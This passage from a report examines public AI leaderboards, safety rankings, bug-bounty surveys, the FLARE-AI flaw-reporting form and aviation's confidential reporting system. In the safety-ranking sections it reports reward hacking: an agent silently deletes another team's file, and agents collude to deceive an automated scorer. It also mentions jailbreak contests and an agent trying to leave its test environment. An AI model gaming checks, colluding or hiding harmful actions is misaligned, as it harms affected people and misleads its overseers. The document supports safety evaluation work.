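A leaderboard compares many companies' models in public, so a developer whose model does badly has a reason to fix it even if nobody files a report. By contrast, a company that runs a bug bounty learns about flaws in its own product and can keep them private. However, a developer on a leaderboard may find it easier to raise its model's score than to improve the model.

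### Models without consent, tests without voters

A leaderboard needs developers to supply models and people to test them. Like any two-sided platform, it can stay empty if each group waits for the other to join.

Leaderboard operators can often do without developers' cooperation, because they don't need permission to test a model that is already available. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, or pay to send questions to most commercial models through an API, which lets one program use another. Operators who use automated tests with fixed questions don't need voters either.

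A lack of cooperation from companies hurts a leaderboard less than it hurt the AI Incident Database, because testers can observe a model's behavior themselves.

### How Chatbot Arena attracted voters

Chatbot Arena, a research project with roots at the University of California, Berkeley, began collecting votes in April 2023. A visitor types any question, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad." The names appear only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the platform chooses the pair, so visitors can't just vote for a favorite company.

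Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Chatbot Arena* that they made more than 50 models free to use on the site to encourage people to take part. The first visitor could therefore benefit from the site even if nobody else voted.

| Date | Total votes | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 240,000 | 90,000 since launch | More than 50 |
| May 2025 | More than 3 million | – | More than 400 |
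| January 2026 | – | 5 million a month | – |
| June 2026 | 82 million | 10 million a month | – |

The first row comes from Chiang and colleagues, the second from a press release by LMArena (2025), as the project was then called, and the last two from Sacra, an investment research firm. The site received 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day in early 2024 and averaged about 200,000 a day between May 2025 and June 2026.

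Most participants contribute little. By January 2024, the average user had voted fewer than three times, and by June 2026 there was one vote for every eight or nine conversations. A leaderboard can run on such small contributions because votes, unlike vulnerability reports, need almost no triage. Software compares each visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same models to look for unusual patterns.

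Growth figures depend on what the operator counts. LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* reports that the platform's community grew more than 25-fold in a year. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* reports that LMArena's monthly active users rose from 800,000 to more than 5 million, about a sixfold increase.

a16z, one of the company's investors, describes a cycle in which more models attract more users, whose votes attract more models. The early figures fit this explanation, since the project reached millions of votes while earning no revenue. It is harder to tell whether the later growth would have continued without special effort, which is the test for critical mass. The company raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at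 $1.7B valuation* (2026). Money on that scale can buy a lot of users.

Others have copied the design for narrower purposes. *DSArena* (2026) applies it to data analysis. It also lists Copilot Arena, which covers code, and SciArena, which covers questions about scientific literature.

### What a rating means

Chatbot Arena estimates ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of pairwise contests. On the chess-style scale that the leaderboard uses, the chance that voters prefer model A to model B is

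P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

where *R*_A and *R*_B are the two ratings. If A has 1,300 points and B has 1,200, the exponent is −0.25 and A's expected win rate is about 64 percent. A 10-point lead gives a win rate of only 51.4 percent, although it can be worth several places in the ranking and a headline.

The method can compare two models that have never been paired with each other, as long as both have been paired with some of the same other models. A win against a strong model counts for more than a win against a weak one.

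The ratings are purely relative, so a model can rank first even if every model on the list is unsafe. They also reflect what voters like, and someone who asks for help with something harmful may well prefer the model that agrees to help. Chiang and colleagues used a filter to flag unsafe conversations, which made up about 3 percent of requests. That was sensible for a public website, but it means the ranking was not designed to show how models handle such requests.

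Popularity and safety can conflict. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company said a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

### The 2025 audit

The most detailed criticism of the ranking came from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They examined about two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They say they began the study after noticing that voters were seeing one of Cohere's models unusually rarely.

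Singh and colleagues' main finding was that developers could enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see how each scored, and publish only the best. From January to March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

Choosing the best score from many versions of a model raises its rating in two ways. The highest score is partly luck if the versions are equally good, but if they differ, the winner may be the one voters like most. Much of the argument that followed was about the size of each effect.

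To measure how much scores vary by chance, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. The company, now called Arena, correctly noted in its published reply that the margins of error overlapped. But when scores vary by chance, a developer can benefit from entering several copies and keeping the best. With margins of about 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. That is enough to pass several rivals, though it raises the expected win rate against an equal opponent only from 50 to 53 percent.

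Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says the error shrinks toward zero as new people vote after the release. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave much larger gains, but they report them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal, fairly objects that the result depends entirely on how much variation the simulation assumes. However, the rebuttal's own simulation used identical submissions, and companies rarely test 27 copies of the same model.

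Singh and colleagues also tried two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. The 38-point gap is slightly more than chance would usually produce, and nine other models scored between them. Arena argues that a gain like this is an improvement, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Its argument depends on whether the version voters prefer is also better at everything else, and whether the public gets the same version.

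In the best-known case, the ranked model differed from the one released to the public. Meta's Llama 4 entry reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard in April 2025, but it was an experimental version that buyers relying on the ranking couldn't use. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." When LMArena tested the version that people could download, it ranked around 32nd.

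### Unequal access to voters

Private testing also gives companies data. A developer that serves its model through its own API can see every question the platform sends, and it sees more if it enters more versions or the platform shows its models more often. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent. On their busiest days, individual OpenAI and Google models took part in up to 34 percent of the contests, compared with 3.3 percent for a model from the startup Reka.

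Arena disputed the figures for open models, saying that they made up 40.9 percent of the contests, not 8.8 percent. The 8.8 percent figure, from Singh and colleagues, covers only fully open-source models, which publish their training data or code as well as their weights. Singh and colleagues count another 29.7 percent for models that publish only their weights, for a total of 38.6 percent, which is close to Arena's figure.

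Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for visitors. This creates a conflict for a platform that needs both voters and developers. Voters come for free access to strong models, so showing weak models equally often could drive voters away. But favoring the best models means small developers wait longer for reliable scores and get less feedback.

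Chatbot Arena data can help a developer train a model specifically to score well on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on data that was 0, 30 or 70 percent from Chatbot Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the platform, using another AI model as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
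|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge didn't improve. Arena replied that a fixed set of questions with an AI judge doesn't represent its live voting. The experiment therefore can't show how many rating points a company would gain, but it does show that training on these data teaches a model something specific to the platform's questions. In Cohere's sample, 7.3 percent of the December 2024 questions also appeared again word for word in January. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) had warned a month before the audit that models could overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

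Retiring models can also distort the rankings, because a retired model's rating rests on old votes. The platform's code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found 205 that it had almost stopped showing, most of them open models. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025, so the ratings of models retired early don't reflect this change. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through a similar shift changed the order of the other three.

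Arena denied favoring anyone. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It promised to mark retired models clearly. It also said that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would label the model's score provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. That rule would cover Meta, which tested 27 versions, but not a company that tested 10.

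In its reply, Arena didn't promise to publish the score of every version tested, which was what Singh and colleagues most wanted. Willison had criticized Arena's first public responses for skipping this point, since hidden scores encourage companies to enter dozens of versions and conceal how well their models usually do. A published list of failed versions would embarrass developers, and some might stop submitting. Arena has more to lose from that now than in 2025, because its revenue comes from labs and other companies that rely on outside evaluation, according to Felicis, an investor. Arena had no revenue when the private testing in the audit took place, so income from the ranked companies can't explain that testing, but it now makes stricter rules more costly to impose.

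### Leaderboards that closed or faded

Other well-known leaderboards had plenty of entries when they ended.

| Leaderboard | Opened | What people contributed | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 2023 | Open models to test | Retired in March 2025 |
| Papers with Code | 2018 | Results from research papers | Closed in July 2025 |
| Dynabench | 2020 | Questions that fooled a model | Faded after a change of operator |

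Hugging Face ran the same automated tests on any open model that a developer submitted to its Open LLM Leaderboard, so the leaderboard needed no voters. Developers had a reason to enter because a hobbyist's model could appear beside one from a large company. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* holds 7,059 datasets from the first version alone, with the last results dated July 2024.

In June 2024, while developers were still submitting models, Hugging Face replaced all six tests on its leaderboard, partly because models were close to the maximum scores and some had trained on the questions. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that in February 2025 Hugging Face had to regrade 3,751 submissions on the new tests because its software had rejected correct math answers that weren't in the expected format. The average math score rose by 4.66 percentage points,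 and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

A month later, burtenshaw, a Hugging Face employee, wrote in a post that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead." He recommended several specialized leaderboards run by other groups and said that sharing the work was more sustainable than relying on a single company. One user replied that independent developers now had nowhere to compare their models with others, because the remaining leaderboards mostly covered large providers. Automated testing had removed the need for voters, but Hugging Face had to pay for the computing used to test every model submitted.

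Papers with Code collected results that researchers had already published, so it could fill thousands of rankings without testing any models itself. Volunteers could edit the tables, much as on Wikipedia. Meta, which had owned the site since 2019, closed it in July 2025 and redirected its address to GitHub. Like the Internet Bug Bounty, it depended on one company's willingness to keep running it.

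Dynabench is the closest predecessor of Chatbot Arena. Researchers at Facebook launched it in 2020 so that people could write questions that a current model got wrong, with the questions getting harder as models improved. Chiang and colleagues credit it with recognizing the weaknesses of fixed tests and say they worked in a similar spirit on a much larger scale. MLCommons, an industry consortium, took over Dynabench in 2022. Dynabench was still hosting contests in 2023, including one in which volunteers looked for harmless-sounding prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. However, it never became a general ranking that developers competed to lead.

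Contributing to Dynabench took more work than using Chatbot Arena and offered less in return. Dynabench contributors, many of them paid crowdworkers, had to find questions that fooled a model, while Chatbot Arena's visitors got help with questions they already had. Dynabench also launched in 2020, when few people outside research wanted to talk to a language model. Two cases are too few to show how much of the difference in growth came from the design.

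Several of these closures happened within a few months of each other. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) also stopped accepting submissions to its leaderboards and archived them in May 2025. At the time, fixed tests were becoming less useful and Chatbot Arena was drawing much of the attention.

### Rankings that measure safety

Operators of safety rankings have mostly avoided depending on volunteers. For HELM Safety, published in November 2024, Stanford University researchers ran 24 models through five existing tests covering risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. They didn't have to recruit voters or persuade developers to take part. Because the tests were already public, others could repeat the work, but developers could also train on the questions.

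MLCommons released AILuminate, a safety benchmark covering 12 kinds of hazard, in December 2024. It published about 12,000 prompts for practice and kept a similar number hidden for the official test. Models receive one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, rather than an exact rank. The grade is based largely on how a model's rate of unsafe answers compares with that of a reference system. At launch, no model was rated Excellent, and only OLMo, which hackers tested at DEF CON in 2024, was rated Poor. Broad grades give developers less reason to chase tiny differences, but they also hide real differences between models with the same grade.

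Gray Swan, a security startup, runs prize contests in which volunteers compete to break anonymous models. The contests are called the Arena but are unrelated to Chatbot Arena. The company uses successful attacks as material for its own automated tests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports 19 contests since September 2024, with 147 models tested and more than $1 million in prizes.

The contest of 16 to 27 November 2026 attracted 4,508 people, about twice as many as the public event at DEF CON in 2023. They sent 5.7 million messages, of which 157,308 (2.8 percent) succeeded. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, broke any model, and they averaged 133 successes each. Many of these successes were probably variations on the same attack, as with the duplicate reports on Bugcrowd in 2020. Gray Swan's totals don't show how many distinct weaknesses the participants found. The success rate per attempt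 ranged from 0.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

| | HELM Safety | AILuminate | Frontier Hazard Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Stanford | MLCommons | Gray Swan |
| First published | November 2024 | December 2024 | December 2026 |
| Main source of money | University and its funders | Consortium members, including AI developers | Gray Swan's own funds |
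| Test questions | Public | Half hidden | Hidden |

Gray Swan launched the tracker on 1 December 2026, with 17 tests and 78 reports on individual models. Gray Swan says it tests each new release and publishes every result, which would prevent the selective publication that Singh and colleagues criticized. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, notes that Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to developers. A developer could use these to prepare for the public tests, and the private results need not appear on the tracker.

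The tracker's most publicized test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a shortcut to a good score instead of doing the job. Gray Swan gave each model 25 scenarios in 11 settings. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using, without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took such shortcuts in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

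The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so buyers can't conclude much from small differences near the top, but the gap between 4 and 63 percent is far too large to be chance. The order also changes with the hazard, which a single overall safety rank would hide. On prompt injection, Google's newest models were among the strongest, while attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 percent of the time.

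Both kinds of funding create possible conflicts of interest. AI developers help pay for AILuminate and helped design it, which may make them more willing to accept a bad grade but also gives them influence over what it tests. Nvidia is working with Gray Swan on 12 more tests, and a Gray Swan co-founder, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Nvidia's model did badly in the published results and OpenAI's did well, so the scores don't suggest a consistent bias. Gray Swan publishes its results by model and setting, but outsiders can't repeat the tests without the hidden questions.

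### Safer models or better scores

Developers cite these rankings when their models do well. Chiang and colleagues described Chatbot Arena as widely cited by leading AI companies within a year of its launch. Anthropic used a Gray Swan test of prompt injection to promote Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The technology press quickly covered the new tracker, including in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). Such publicity gives companies a reason to care about a safety score that they wouldn't have if the score were in a database nobody read.

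It's much harder to find a model that a developer made safer because of a ranking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of Gray Swan's runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 percent. But both models came out before the tracker, so competition for a place on it can't have caused the improvement. Earlier contests, private evaluations or the company's own research might have helped. There is better evidence for the effect of the small 2024 event at DEF CON, which led to a change in OLMo's documentation.

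In the best-documented case of a leaderboard influencing a model, competition led Meta to customize a version of Llama 4 that voters liked. It's reasonable to expect developers to tune models to safety scores too. Suppose that 1,000 jailbreaks work on a model and a public test contains 100 of them. A developer who blocks only those 100 gets a perfect score, even though the other 900 still work. The developer could also make the model refuse anything that resembles a test question, so a safety ranking, like a bounty, also needs to count wrongly refused requests.

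Still, training on the test can be useful when the test consists of real attacks. Blocking 100 working jailbreaks removes 100 ways to misuse a model, whereas teaching it to win more votes on trivia and puzzles does little for anyone. A leaderboard's operator could therefore release old attacks in batches, as Bieringer and colleagues suggest companies do with harmful prompts, and rank models on new ones to keep the scores meaningful. Finding new attacks requires a steady supply of volunteers, which Gray Swan already has.

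Hiding a test's questions helps prevent developers from gaming it, but the models may still cheat. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. An operator who reads only the final scores could mistake successful cheating for skill, so someone also has to check how the models earned them, which would bring back some of the triage work that automated scoring had removed.

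## Surveys and interviews with people who report flaws and people who receive them

Platform records show when people stop contributing but rarely why. Surveys and interviews can supply some of the reasons, but most people who answer them are still taking part.

### What bug hunters say they want

*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad et al., 2023) is the most detailed study of people who report vulnerabilities. In 2019, the researchers asked 56 bug hunters to list everything that affected their participation, then reduced the answers to 54 factors. In a second survey, 159 hunters rated each factor. To recruit them, the researchers wrote to 586 people who had a public report on HackerOne or Bugcrowd from the first half of 2020, and at most 27 percent replied. They also interviewed 24 people.

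The researchers turned the ratings into weights with the Bradley–Terry model, which Chatbot Arena also uses. If two factors have weights *a* and *b*, the chance that a hunter considers the first more important is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The table gives five of the ten benefits they studied.

| Benefit of bug hunting | Listed it unprompted (of 56) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 42 | 0.191 |
| Learning | 32 | 0.170 |
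| Enjoyment | 20 | 0.140 |
| Legal safe harbor | 4 | 0.118 |
| Reputation | 14 | 0.048 |

By these weights, a hunter would choose money over reputation 80 percent of the time. Learning has nearly as much weight as money, and 18 of the 24 interviewees said they learned by reading other people's published reports. A platform that publishes its reports therefore gives newcomers a reason to visit before they have anything to submit. Four interviewees described hunters copying a published attack and trying it on other companies, so publishing may also lead to more duplicate reports.

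The hunters' main complaint was slow or missing replies, which had the highest weight of 16 challenges. Dissatisfaction with the reply came second, usually because the company had rated the bug as less serious than the hunter expected or called it a duplicate. In the reporter's decision formula, both problems lower *p*, the chance that the recipient acts on the report. Two interviewees said they sometimes don't report a possible bug because they expect an argument over whether the rules cover it. The company never learns about those bugs, which may make its confirmed rate look better.

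### Fear of legal action

The hunters' answers about the law seem contradictory. They rated safe harbor as the fourth most important benefit of bug bounties, but rated legal threats as the second least important challenge. Only two of the 56 people in the first survey listed legal threats.

Sixteen interviewees said bounties without a safe harbor were risky, and six of them would not consider working on one. Eight recalled cases of companies taking legal action against hunters. Hunters who avoid risky programs will seldom be threatened with legal action, so safe harbor may matter a great deal to them even though they rarely worry about being sued. Five interviewees did not think safe harbor was essential. One said the law in their country already protected researchers, and another assumed that every HackerOne program included it.

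These numbers can't be applied directly to AI, because the hunters mostly work under published rules about what they may test, while people who probe a chatbot for bias or dangerous advice often have no such rules. There also seems to be no before-and-after study of whether a safe harbor brings in more reports, so the best evidence is still what people say they would do.

### What recipients say

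Recipients often find reports unpleasant. GitHub's *An analysis on developer-security researcher interactions in the vulnerability disclosure process* (2021), based on interviews from November 2020 to March 2021, quotes one open-source maintainer's first reaction: "Oh no, how bad is it now?" Many of the maintainers did not find security researchers especially welcoming and had almost no contact with them except when a report arrived.

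*You've Got Your Nice List of Bugs, Now What?* (Alomar, Wijesekera and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with security practitioners, which found that organizations may also take on vulnerability management to comply with rules. Opening a reporting channel can satisfy that motive even if nobody uses the channel.

Companies tend to fear a flood of bad reports before they launch a program. Walshe and Simpson (2022) surveyed 39 security professionals, interviewed eight, and found that many such problems continued after launch. Rivera Pérez, Tjin Tjoen Jin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people at 15 organizations between February 2025 and January 2026 for *People were not happy when admitting mistakes*. The organizations did face high volume, poor reports and short staffing, but these problems were usually milder than they had expected. Newer difficulties included colleagues' defensiveness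 about publicly admitting mistakes.

That sample probably leans toward programs that work well. The researchers approached 25 organizations with public disclosure policies, 48 companies to try to include some without such policies, and their own contacts. The final sample had 12 organizations with programs and three without, and ten of the 15 were in the Netherlands. Only seven of the interviewees had been present when their organization's program began, so the others could not compare their own early fears with what happened.

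Reporters' experiences only partly match the recipients' account. Rivera Pérez and colleagues cite an earlier study by van Hove and colleagues, in which organizations with a disclosure policy answered reports more often and fixed more vulnerabilities than those without one. But about half of the vulnerabilities reported to organizations with a policy were still unanswered or unresolved after 90 days. Staff can find a workload manageable partly because they leave many reports waiting.

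The interviews also ended just before AI tools sharply increased the number of reports at several programs. Ticong (2026) reports in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* that by August 2026 Apple had capped open reports to its bounty because unvalidated AI findings had flooded its review queue. Apple may receive far more reports than the organizations in the study, but a company launching a program now shouldn't rely on a description of 2025 as "manageable."

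AI may also be changing what recipients think they owe reporters. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, taught new team members that they owed researchers quick replies and credit because researchers offered rare insight and kept it confidential. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that this no longer holds, because maintainers and attackers can now run the same AI models as researchers, and because the hard part is working out which findings are real, and a stranger can't help with that.

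If other maintainers agree, hunters' biggest complaint is likely to get worse. But the argument is weaker for flaws in how AI systems behave. A maintainer can scan their own code with a model, but a developer can't easily reproduce what a nurse or a teenager in distress will ask a chatbot, so an outsider's report may still contain something the developer could not have found alone.

### The 2025 proposal

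AI researchers have sought similar protections and reporting channels. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors, argues that the AI community should adopt three practices from software security: outsiders submit flaw reports, and developers run disclosure programs and offer safe harbor.

Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that outside researchers find flaws that companies miss, and that a flaw in one model often exists in similar ones. But a company's terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which can make ordinary testing a breach of contract. They say many researchers therefore don't report what they find, or tell only one of the affected companies, but they don't give a number.

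Under the proposed safe harbor, a company would promise not to take legal action against a researcher unless there was evidence that the researcher had broken its published rules. The proposal also includes a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to the affected companies and decide how long to wait before making it public. The waiting period matters because a flaw shared by ten models stays dangerous until the last developer has dealt with it.

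A company's promise also doesn't bind prosecutors, so it does little to protect researchers whose evidence is itself illegal to possess.

It is unclear which developers, if any, have adopted the proposed legal language, but some have introduced related measures. Anthropic's disclosure form on HackerOne accepts anonymous reports, and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers some problems that a security bounty would exclude. Neither measure is a safe harbor for research on every kind of flaw, and both companies may have introduced them for reasons other than the proposal.

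Some evaluators have made commitments of their own. Transluce promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to give developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks. The policy classes most problems with a model's behavior separately, as "behavioral flaws." It follows an AI Evaluator Forum standard that requires evaluators to publish such a policy. The standard covers organizations that test AI professionally, which are the least likely to be deterred by the lack of a reporting form.

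### Short forms and detailed reports

The same research community then built a reporting tool, FLARE-AI. Longpre and colleagues drew on their comparison of 12 reporting systems to design it, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academic researchers and nine worked for AI developers. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had previously found.

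Many of the AI researchers interviewed did not know that reporting channels existed, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so they had not yet had to consider the length of the form or the risk of a lawsuit. The forms differ greatly between channels, as this selection from the comparison shows.

| Reporting system | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information covered | Anonymous reports |
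|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security form | 4 | 7 | 11 | No |
| Anthropic on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | 10 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 | Yes |
| CERT | 13 | 23–29 | 13 | Yes |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 | Yes |

The number of fields on a reporting form is a poor guide to how much a recipient learns. OpenAI's seven fields cover more kinds of information than the AI Incident Database's 19, because one open text box can hold answers to several questions. But free text is harder for software to sort, and a reporter may leave out a detail nobody specifically requested.

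Reporters told Longpre and colleagues that a long list of required questions would discourage them, but recipients wanted more detail. To find the cause of a bad answer from Claude, for example, Anthropic needs to know the model and version, and whether the person used the website, the programming interface or another company's product. Developers also asked for the reporter's country because their own legal duties vary by location. Coordinators wanted to know whether the flaw was already public, which only CERT's and Google's forms asked.

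Recipients want some information that reporters can't know. An early version of the form included a question about which factors had caused a flaw, such as the training data or the hidden instructions a company gives its model. Academic researchers pointed out that outsiders usually can't tell.

FLARE-AI is meant to satisfy both sides by asking different people different questions. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already happened, whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the third is yes, the form directs the person to the proper authorities and does not accept the material. The other two answers determine which later questions appear. Someone reporting an accidental failure, for instance, doesn't have to answer questions about attackers' methods.

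The form requires six fields, although one passage of the paper gives six to eight, and reporters can fill in up to 30. They can answer "unknown" and leave out their contact details. The form then produces a file that other organizations' software can read, and the reporter can download it or send it to several recipients at once.

A single shared form with six required fields saves little effort when a flaw affects one company's product, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's own forms require fewer fields. It helps more when a flaw affects several systems. Without it, someone reporting the same problem to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT would have to complete about 30 required fields on four forms. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that notifying a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

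Recipients don't save time in the same way. If one report goes to ten developers and each spends six hours checking it, they spend 60 hours in total, however quickly the reporter filled in the form. Short reports could take even longer to check if staff have to ask for missing details, which they can't do when an anonymous reporter left no address. Security researchers also warned that near-identical reports could flood the system. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, so recipients would have to spot the duplicates themselves.

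A coordinator could reduce this repeated work by checking each report once for everyone. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes a connection between FLARE-AI and VINCE, the system CERT uses to coordinate vulnerability reports. CERT's experts and the university's AI security team review incoming reports and, if a report deserves it, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. This small group of specialists could become a bottleneck if many people use the form.

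The design is sensible, but nobody has shown that it produces more reports. The team used trial sessions to find and fix confusing wording and missing options, but did not compare how many people would finish a short form versus a long one. Longpre and colleagues list the design's effect on reporting rates as a question for future research.

### FLARE-AI's own cold start

FLARE-AI opened to the public as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues wrote then that report delivery was "not fully active" and that only a few organizations had agreed to receive them. As of early December, there seems to be no public announcement that full delivery works and no published count of reports.

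Even FLARE-AI's operators may find it hard to count reports, because a person can create a report, download it and email it to a company without the site keeping a copy. Not keeping copies protects reporters, but it also prevents the site from building up a public collection that would attract readers and help newcomers learn. The recipients' records would be a better source for a count, especially if they showed which reports led to a repair.

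The project has avoided some common mistakes. A reporter can use its directory of 15 reporting systems and its downloadable report even if nobody else takes part. Its designers also consulted recipients before launch, much as CVE's founders recruited the makers of security tools. But consultation, like a seat on CVE's early board, is weak evidence of commitment, because a developer may have commented on a prototype without assigning anyone to read the reports.

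In *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), Rumman Chowdhury, who ran Twitter's bias contest, says that FLARE-AI could be useful, but that such projects have to cope with large numbers of reports, many of them minor, and need backing from credible organizations. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June could provide that backing. It would require NIST to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and to maintain a central database of them. NIST would bring authority, but two months earlier it had stopped trying to analyze every entry in its existing vulnerability database, so without more staff it might make the volume of reports harder to handle.

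### Stated motives and actual behavior

People's answers don't always match what they do. Hunters ranked money first, but their measured response to higher rewards is modest except for the most valuable bugs. They ranked reputation near the bottom, but hunters send many reports to unpaid programs on Bugcrowd, where points can earn them invitations to paid private ones. Five interviewees told Akgul and colleagues that reputation helped them get such invitations, and hunters rated these invitations among the more useful things a platform offers. Hunters may value reputation mainly for the work it brings.

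Hunters gave a program's age one of the lowest weights among 15 factors in choosing where to work, although reports to a new program usually peak within weeks and then fall. Eleven interviewees said they used age to judge how many other hunters had already searched. People can give a low rating to a factor that strongly affects their behavior if they care about what it indicates rather than the factor itself. An operator who designed a platform from the ratings alone would give too little attention to its launch.

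Anonymity is easier to check against behavior. About 16 percent of submissions to the AI Incident Database were anonymous. The share rises to 37 percent without the lead editor's submissions, so many outside contributors use the option. Most of them were forwarding news stories, though, and some may have left out their names only to save time. People with inside knowledge of a failure would have much stronger reasons to hide their identity, but few of the database's entries come from them.

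Nearly everyone in these studies had already reported something, received reports or worked on the subject professionally. Akgul and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed people who wanted to join bug bounties but couldn't. Their main recruiting method required a published report, so it excluded anyone who had never submitted one for fear of a lawsuit. Low concern about legal threats among the participants is therefore weak evidence of how many others stayed away because of them.

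Researchers should be able to find some people who discover flaws but don't report them. Zhu and colleagues note that many jailbreaks end up on social media instead of reaching the developer. Researchers could ask the people who post them whether they knew of a reporting channel, whether they tried it, and what would have made them use it.

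## Confidential incident sharing between companies

People outside a company can report only the failures they see. If an AI agent tries to leave its test environment and an engineer stops it, the company may be the only one that knows, and it has reasons to keep quiet. Databases built from press reports seldom include such events. Most proposals for getting companies to share them copy a system that US aviation has used since 1976.

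### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

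The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, opened a reporting program in May 1975. Few people used it, even though the FAA repeatedly promised not to punish those who did. According to Aero Crew News' *NASA’s ASRS*, pilots saw filing a report as "confessing a crime to the police." The FAA then asked NASA, a research agency with no power to punish pilots, to redesign and run the program. *NASA aviation safety reporting system* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) reports that the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter. The change of operator probably mattered a great deal, though NASA also changed the design.

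The system is confidential but not anonymous. Two analysts, most of them experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter with questions, which would be impossible if reports were fully anonymous. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, as proof of filing, and destroys the original, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The FAA is not allowed to ask who filed a report, and NASA is not allowed to reveal it.

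Filing a report can also protect pilots from penalties. If a pilot breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within 10 days, the FAA may still find that a violation occurred but won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime or an accident, and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years.

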